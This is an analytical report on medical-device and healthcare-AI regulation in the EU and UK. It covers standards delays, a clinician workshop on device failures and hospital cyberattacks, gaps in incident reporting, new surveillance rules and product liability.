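It is also unclear how much of the Act will apply to devices in 2028. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) reports that the industry failed to have the AI requirements applied through device law alone. Instead, the amended Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, allows particular duties to be limited where device law protects people at least as well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to adopt the detailed rules. Its separate December 2025 bill goes further and, Taylor Wessing notes, would apply the AI Act to devices only to a limited extent. Standards committees and manufacturers are therefore preparing for duties that may be reduced before they take effect. Britain's unfinished reforms caused similar but worse guesswork in 2022.

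### How far standards can help

The European Commission explains in its guidance that EU product law deliberately leaves technical detail to standards. The presumption of conformity from a listed standard matters most to small firms, which can rarely afford to build their own case for compliance. This presumption is the best argument for treating a missing standard as a serious problem. However, the consultant Eamonn Hoxey points out in a BSI paper that even a standard written at the Commission's request gives no presumption of conformity until the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

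Agreeing on a standard can take years. Committees work by consensus, which formally means that no important interest keeps up its opposition on a substantial issue. In May 2021 CEN and CENELEC accepted a request to write or revise more than 200 device standards by 27 May 2024. The first list of standards under the Medical Device Regulation had five entries, and nine more soon followed. The current standard for detecting holes in medical gloves joined the list in April 2025, almost four years after the request (European Commission, 2026). Gloves change very little, but a detailed test for one kind of AI model could be obsolete by the time a committee agreed on it. Standards for processes, or for results such as detection rates, are therefore probably a better use of the effort.

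BSI sells standards and examines devices, so it had something to gain from a call for more standards. The MHRA's former devices director is now a senior vice president at BSI, according to Citeline's *Tunbridge*. On BSI's podcast, The Standards Show, BSI representative Rob Turpin discussed how the white paper's findings would feed into device standards. But most of the people the project consulted did not sell standards. The trouble with the AI Act's timetable is stronger evidence that the call was not biased, because that trouble would have happened without BSI's partnership with UCL.

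Some of the missing decisions are judgements about fairness rather than technical questions. Engineers can measure the difference in detection rates between lighter and darker skin, but patients have a stake in how much difference to accept. If a committee settles the figure, it matters who sits on the committee and whether outsiders can follow its work. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, the EU's complaints body, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more open (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

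Onitiu, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), in *Thinking around Corners*, think regulators should worry less about isolated gaps and more about how developers make decisions on safety and performance. They partly agree with Brass and Mkwashi, since they too find that work on standards for medical AI has produced few specific, practical requirements. They are also concerned that manufacturers' statements of intended use concentrate on patient safety and neglect patient benefit.

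A hospital alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, might catch 90 of 100 cases at one setting and raise 400 false alarms. At a stricter setting, it might catch 80 and raise 100. The stricter setting misses more cases but could save more lives on a short-staffed ward, where nurses may start to ignore an alarm that is so often false. A standard could require the developer to test both settings on real wards and record why it chose one. The examiner would still need enough clinical knowledge to judge the reasons.

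## Device failures in hospitals and who reports them

A developer can learn whether nurses ignore a sepsis alarm only by watching a ward use it. *Emerging Digital Technologies in Patient Care*, the Reg-MedTech team's report on its workshop with clinicians, similarly concluded that standards and policies needed to draw more on the daily experience of people who use medical software. The workshop took place on 23 February 2023 at Goodenough College in London. Isabel Straw, a doctor then studying for a PhD in healthcare AI at UCL, published the detailed findings in 2024 with Brass, Mkwashi and three research assistants.

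### A day of simulated emergencies

The 52 participants came from the UK, the EU and the United States. Twenty were clinicians, 14 were academics, six worked for manufacturers or developers, five were regulatory consultants, four came from standards bodies and three came from public bodies. There was no category for patients. Straw, Brass and Mkwashi invited the participants largely through their own professional networks, so the group probably knew and cared more about device security than most hospital staff do.

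The day began with expert talks and a general discussion. Small groups then worked through six fictional emergencies, each based on published cases. Five note-takers wrote down what people said, without audio or video recording. Four of the researchers later carried out a thematic analysis, labelling passages in the notes by topic and grouping the labels into broader themes. Confidentiality probably made it easier for people to talk about mistakes, but nobody can check the quotations against a recording or the anecdotes against hospital records.

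In the intensive care scenario, a ventilator malfunction sends patients into cardiac arrest. The ventilators can change their own settings, and the staff can't interpret the settings they see. The group had to decide what to do immediately, then discuss what such machines mean for life support. Straw and colleagues cite a report of similar real failures, in which several cardiac arrests followed algorithmic errors in a series of ventilators.

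The clinicians first thought of Copenhagen in 1952, when medical students kept polio patients alive by squeezing bags of air by hand. They considered disconnecting everyone from the ventilators but recognised how hard that would be. A unit with 12 ventilated patients would need 12 people squeezing bags at any moment, plus others to relieve them. Patients whose machines were working properly would get worse care, but leaving the machines on could cause another cardiac arrest.

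To choose well, the staff would need to know whether the fault affected every ventilator or only one software version, and whether they could lock a machine at fixed settings. The group lacked this kind of knowledge. Its members thought the main problem was trust in a machine they didn't understand, and said they had "never had a training day on what would happen in this scenario". Training would solve only part of the problem, because a readable display and a manual mode have to be designed into the machine. A technical standard could require both.

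In three other scenarios, cyberattacks on hospital medicine hit various combinations of chemotherapy plans, drug pumps, patient records, laboratory equipment and scanners. All the groups wanted to declare a major incident, as hospitals do after a bombing or a large fire, because this brings in extra staff and gives senior people defined roles. They preferred to shut the equipment down, though they accepted that this might be unnecessary and could cause more harm. Some planned to give drugs by gravity drip and worried that younger colleagues had never learned how.

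These groups also ranked patients by how much their treatment depended on the compromised equipment. They expected the worst outcomes for patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid that doctors manage with repeated blood tests, or cauda equina syndrome, a compression of nerves in the lower spine that needs an urgent scan. This ranking is probably the workshop's most useful result for hospitals, which could prepare a similar list before an attack.

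The surgical group had to care for a woman in labour with a breech baby and a spinal cord stimulator that nobody knew anything about. They concentrated on the medicine they understood and did not address the device. Representatives of standards bodies warned that nobody would record the case as an adverse outcome, and clinicians agreed that a report was unlikely.

In the general practice scenario, a teenager's seizures had returned, apparently because someone had tampered with her epilepsy app. The doctors expected staff to tell her to avoid the app or even the phone. They also discussed informing her parents, the police and the Ministry of Defence. The paper does not list the MHRA among those they would tell, although the MHRA would need to know about the incident if the app was a medical device.

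### Trust, then the off switch

The central finding is that clinicians tend to trust a device completely until someone gives them a reason to doubt it, and then they want to switch it off. One participant said, figuratively, that "99.9% of clinicians wouldn't expect a device to fail". Others agreed that they would be very unlikely to suspect an implanted device of causing a patient's symptoms.

Hospital staff can harm patients by trusting a faulty device or by abandoning working ones after a fault. If a glucose sensor wrongly shows a normal reading for a patient who is sweating and confused, a doctor who trusts the reading may look for another cause while the patient's blood sugar keeps falling. If the hospital then removes all its sensors because one was faulty, other patients lose a warning system that worked.

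The evidence is weaker for the claim about trust, which rests on what participants said about themselves and their colleagues. The scenarios could test only how people behave once they have doubts, because participants were told or given strong hints that a device had failed. Switching off an imaginary ventilator also carries no risk, and the same clinicians might be slower to do it on a real ward. Still, their reaction was much the same across quite different specialties, and it is sensible for people who can't check whether a machine is safe.

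### How the evidence of a failure disappears

One clinician described a 35-year-old woman with diabetes who died unexpectedly while using an insulin pump. The clinician asked the coroner whether the pump could have contributed to her death. By then her husband had thrown the pump away, and no one had examined it.

The pump may have worked perfectly. But if it had delivered too much insulin, the evidence would have disappeared in stages:

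1. The clinical team doesn't suspect the pump at the time of death, so nobody secures it.
2. The family throws it away, along with any record in its memory of doses and alarms.
3. The coroner has no device to examine and can't establish whether it contributed.
4. The clinician has only a suspicion and may decide that it isn't worth reporting.
5. The manufacturer hears nothing, or receives a report without the pump and can't reproduce the fault.
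6. The regulator can't connect this death with a similar one in another city.

Cases are lost at each step between a device failure and a report, and these losses multiply. Suppose the same pump fault kills 40 people around the country. Staff suspect the pump in one case out of five, someone keeps it in half of those cases, and half of those lead to a report. The regulator then receives two reports, and two unexplained deaths among many thousands of users could easily look like coincidence. These figures are invented because the workshop did not measure how often devices fail or how often staff report failures.

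A network connection could help, because a pump that regularly sent its dose record to the manufacturer would leave evidence even after it was thrown away, provided that someone knew to ask for the record.

Other stories from the workshop show different ways a failure can escape notice. Staff performed an emergency caesarean on the wrong woman after the communication lines of two fetal heart monitors overlapped and one baby's readings appeared under the other mother's name. Both monitors may have measured correctly, so the fault might not appear in a report about either one alone. In another case, malfunctioning radiological equipment gave about three dozen patients radiation doses above the reference level. Straw and colleagues say several of the events they collected had gone unreported. They published the stories as participants told them, without independent checks.

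### Clinicians and manufacturers disagree

Clinicians at the workshop said they "don't have time to report this" and that manufacturers should monitor the devices they sell. Manufacturers replied that clinicians are responsible for the outcomes of patients with implanted devices. They added that when a company takes a device back and tries to make it fail again, it often can't find the cause, and that commercial confidentiality limits what it can tell the hospital. Some worried about frightening patients over a harmless software bug in a machine as important as a ventilator, or spending millions on a needless recall.

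The participants disagreed about whether clinicians have to report device incidents, and both sides had a point. Under British device law, manufacturers must report serious incidents, but clinicians' reports to the MHRA are voluntary. However, the General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, tells them to report device incidents that put patients at risk.

Neither clinicians nor manufacturers can identify device failures reliably on their own. A doctor who sees a patient collapse doesn't know that the same pump model failed in two other hospitals last month. The manufacturer may have complaints and data from all three hospitals without knowing that the patient collapsed. The clinicians' complaint about time is therefore also a safety concern, because the manufacturer's surveillance depends partly on what they report.

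Straw and colleagues recommend that hospitals plan for cyberattacks as they do for other major incidents, with clinical steps and an order of priority for patients. They want training on digital devices in medical schools, staff inductions and courses from the Royal Colleges, the professional bodies for medical specialties. Manufacturers, they say, should give clinicians an easy way to check how a device is performing, and "how-to" cards instead of long manuals. They also want the MHRA to visit medical schools and hospitals to explain how to report problems, and call for research on the symptoms that digital failures cause, so that doctors can recognise them.

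Most of the paper's recommendations are sensible and need few resources, but some would add work for people who already say they have no time. One is that hospital staff and equipment teams should monitor software-based devices continuously. The paper makes no specific recommendation about keeping a device after an unexplained death, although the clinician who told the insulin pump story suggested collecting devices and perhaps giving them to the police. A hospital rule requiring this would have stopped the chain of losses at its second step.

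The researchers acknowledge that the workshop sample was small and unrepresentative, and they would have liked to include more specialties, including radiology, where digital tools are spreading quickly. The workshop is good evidence that these problems exist, but it can't reliably show how common they are.

### Britain's new surveillance duties

Great Britain's stricter surveillance law of June 2025 requires manufacturers to have a surveillance plan for each device, look for trends in its performance and write regular reports. They generally have 15 days after learning of a serious incident to report it. MHRA guidance previously allowed 30. The limit is ten days for a death or an unexpected serious decline in health, and two days for a serious threat to public health.

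These rules support the clinicians' view that manufacturers should monitor their products, since a manufacturer can't simply wait for complaints. But the deadlines start when the company learns of an incident, so in the insulin pump case they might never have started.

The National Commission asked the public and the health sector about post-market surveillance half a year after the new rules began. Its call for evidence ran from 19 December 2025 to 2 February 2026 and drew 761 responses: 511 from individuals, 238 from organisations and the rest unspecified. According to the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare Call for Evidence* (2026), between 61% and 68% of each main group thought the surveillance framework was insufficient. Even in industry, the most satisfied group, only 23% of respondents thought it was sufficient.

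Respondents chose to take part, so these percentages don't measure national opinion. Some may also have judged the rules without knowing that they had just changed. But the call for evidence fills a gap in the workshop, because patients and members of the public could answer. Its responses are also consistent with the workshop, as healthcare professionals said that staff under-report safety incidents and that workload is a significant reason.

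Anyone can use the Yellow Card scheme to tell the MHRA about a suspected problem with a medicine. Some professionals didn't know that the scheme also covers medical devices, including those that use AI. One asked for a central system for AI errors "that mirrors the MHRA Yellow Card system". A separate scheme for AI might make patterns easier to spot, but a busy nurse would have to know whether the faulty device contained AI. Better publicity and a shorter form for the existing scheme seem worth trying first.

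### The Commission's proposals

HTN reports that the Commission's final recommendations in September 2026 call for manufacturers to report more regularly on how AI devices perform and to have a process for disclosing when performance gets worse. The Commission also wants improvements to the Yellow Card scheme and fines for manufacturers that break the law. The MHRA adds that the public should be able to search for safety information on a particular AI device, including adverse incidents.

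The National AI Commission also discussed giving professionals and healthcare providers better feedback on the incidents they report, according to the minutes of its third meeting. Someone who reports a fault and never hears back has little reason to report the next one.

Its most important proposal is probably continuous monitoring, because that depends less on a clinician suspecting a fault. For example, a hospital could send the settings its ventilators select automatically to a central system, which would alert staff if the settings shifted sharply after a software update, so that they could investigate before a patient was harmed. Monitoring is harder for a program that reads scans or photographs, since someone has to find out later whether each answer was right. When the melanoma program flags a possible cancer, a biopsy may show whether it was right, but a patient whom it wrongly clears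 may not have a biopsy.

Several respondents to the call for evidence also worried that surveillance would give companies inappropriate access to patients' data. Hospitals may lack the staff to carry out surveillance. Jennifer Dixon, head of the Commission's research partner, the Health Foundation, said the real test would be whether the NHS has the capacity, skills and systems to monitor AI at the scale needed.

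The proposals would give manufacturers, hospitals, professionals and regulators distinct duties under what HTN calls a "shared-responsibility model". A contract between the manufacturer and the hospital would specify who controls which risks once the device is in use. This is the most direct answer to the argument at the workshop. Some companies have also moved closer to the clinicians' position. At a roundtable the Commission's organisers held with industry in February 2026, participants said that clinicians' reports were not enough and suggested building logs into the products.

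| Problem raised at the workshop | Surveillance rules of June 2025 | National Commission's proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians don't suspect the device | Little direct effect | Continuous monitoring could detect some faults without them |
| Clinicians lack time to report or don't know how | Little direct effect | Improve the Yellow Card scheme |
| The device disappears after a death | Little direct effect | Monitoring data might survive the device |
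| Manufacturers share too little | Shorter deadlines for reports to the MHRA | Regular performance reports, searchable safety information and fines |
| Nobody agrees on who must keep watch | Clearer duties for manufacturers | Separate duties for each party, written into contracts |

The government has accepted all of the Commission's recommendations, but this doesn't by itself create a new duty for anyone. The first steps are modest. According to Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026), besides running the next phase of the AI Airlock, the MHRA promised draft guidance by December 2026 on managing changes to AI devices and a 2027 consultation on which products count as devices and how to classify them.

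The MHRA's *What the National Commission's recommendations mean for you* (2026) describes possible benefits for clinicians, such as clearer responsibilities, stronger training and easier ways to give feedback. These closely match the complaints made at the workshop, but staff will notice a difference only if the new system takes less of their time.

### Who is liable when several parties contribute

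When a ventilator fails and a patient suffers brain damage, it can be hard to say who owes the patient compensation. The manufacturer's algorithm might have chosen a dangerous setting because another company's sensor sent a bad reading. The hospital might have delayed a software update, and a nurse might have missed an alarm. Mkwashi and Brass are concerned about liability spread among several parties in this way. Straw and colleagues cite Mkwashi and Brass's white paper on the added difficulty when a system acts without a person approving each step. A doctor can't reasonably be held responsible for a decision that the machine made and displayed in a form nobody could read.

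Respondents to the call for evidence disagreed about who should be liable. Some would hold the healthcare professional liable, others the organisation that deploys the AI, and others the manufacturer. Many wanted to divide liability according to who controlled what. Companies at the February roundtable warned that clinicians could become "liability sinks", people who take the blame for failures in systems they didn't design. According to the minutes of its second meeting, the National AI Commission agreed that unclear liability was a significant obstacle to the use of AI in healthcare.

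The EU has gone further than Britain in changing the law. Its new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove only that the product was defective and caused the harm, not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect that arises after the sale because of an update it controls or because it failed to supply a necessary security update.

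In the ventilator case, the patient could claim full compensation from any company liable under the directive and leave the companies to divide the cost among themselves. A court could order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the machine's logs, and presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refused. If technical complexity made proof excessively difficult, the court could also presume a defect or a causal link, provided the patient had shown that it was likely. These rules address much of the problem of having several manufacturers in one chain, but national law still determines whether the hospital or the nurse was negligent.

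The directive does not apply in Great Britain. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 also makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness, but it is uncertain whether the Act covers software supplied only as a download. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, began reviewing this area in 2025. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers, has been working on a legal statement about liability for harm from AI. The statement can't change the law, but it can explain how courts would probably apply it. It was due shortly when the law firm Browne Jacobson discussed it in *AI in healthcare*.

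Besides calling for clearer contracts, the National Commission asked the health department to bring healthcare organisations together to make sure that patients can obtain redress when AI-assisted care falls below a reasonable standard. A contract can settle in advance whether the hospital or the manufacturer pays for a missed update, but not the patient's claim, because the patient never signed it. Someone would also still have to keep the ventilator and its logs long enough to find out what went wrong.
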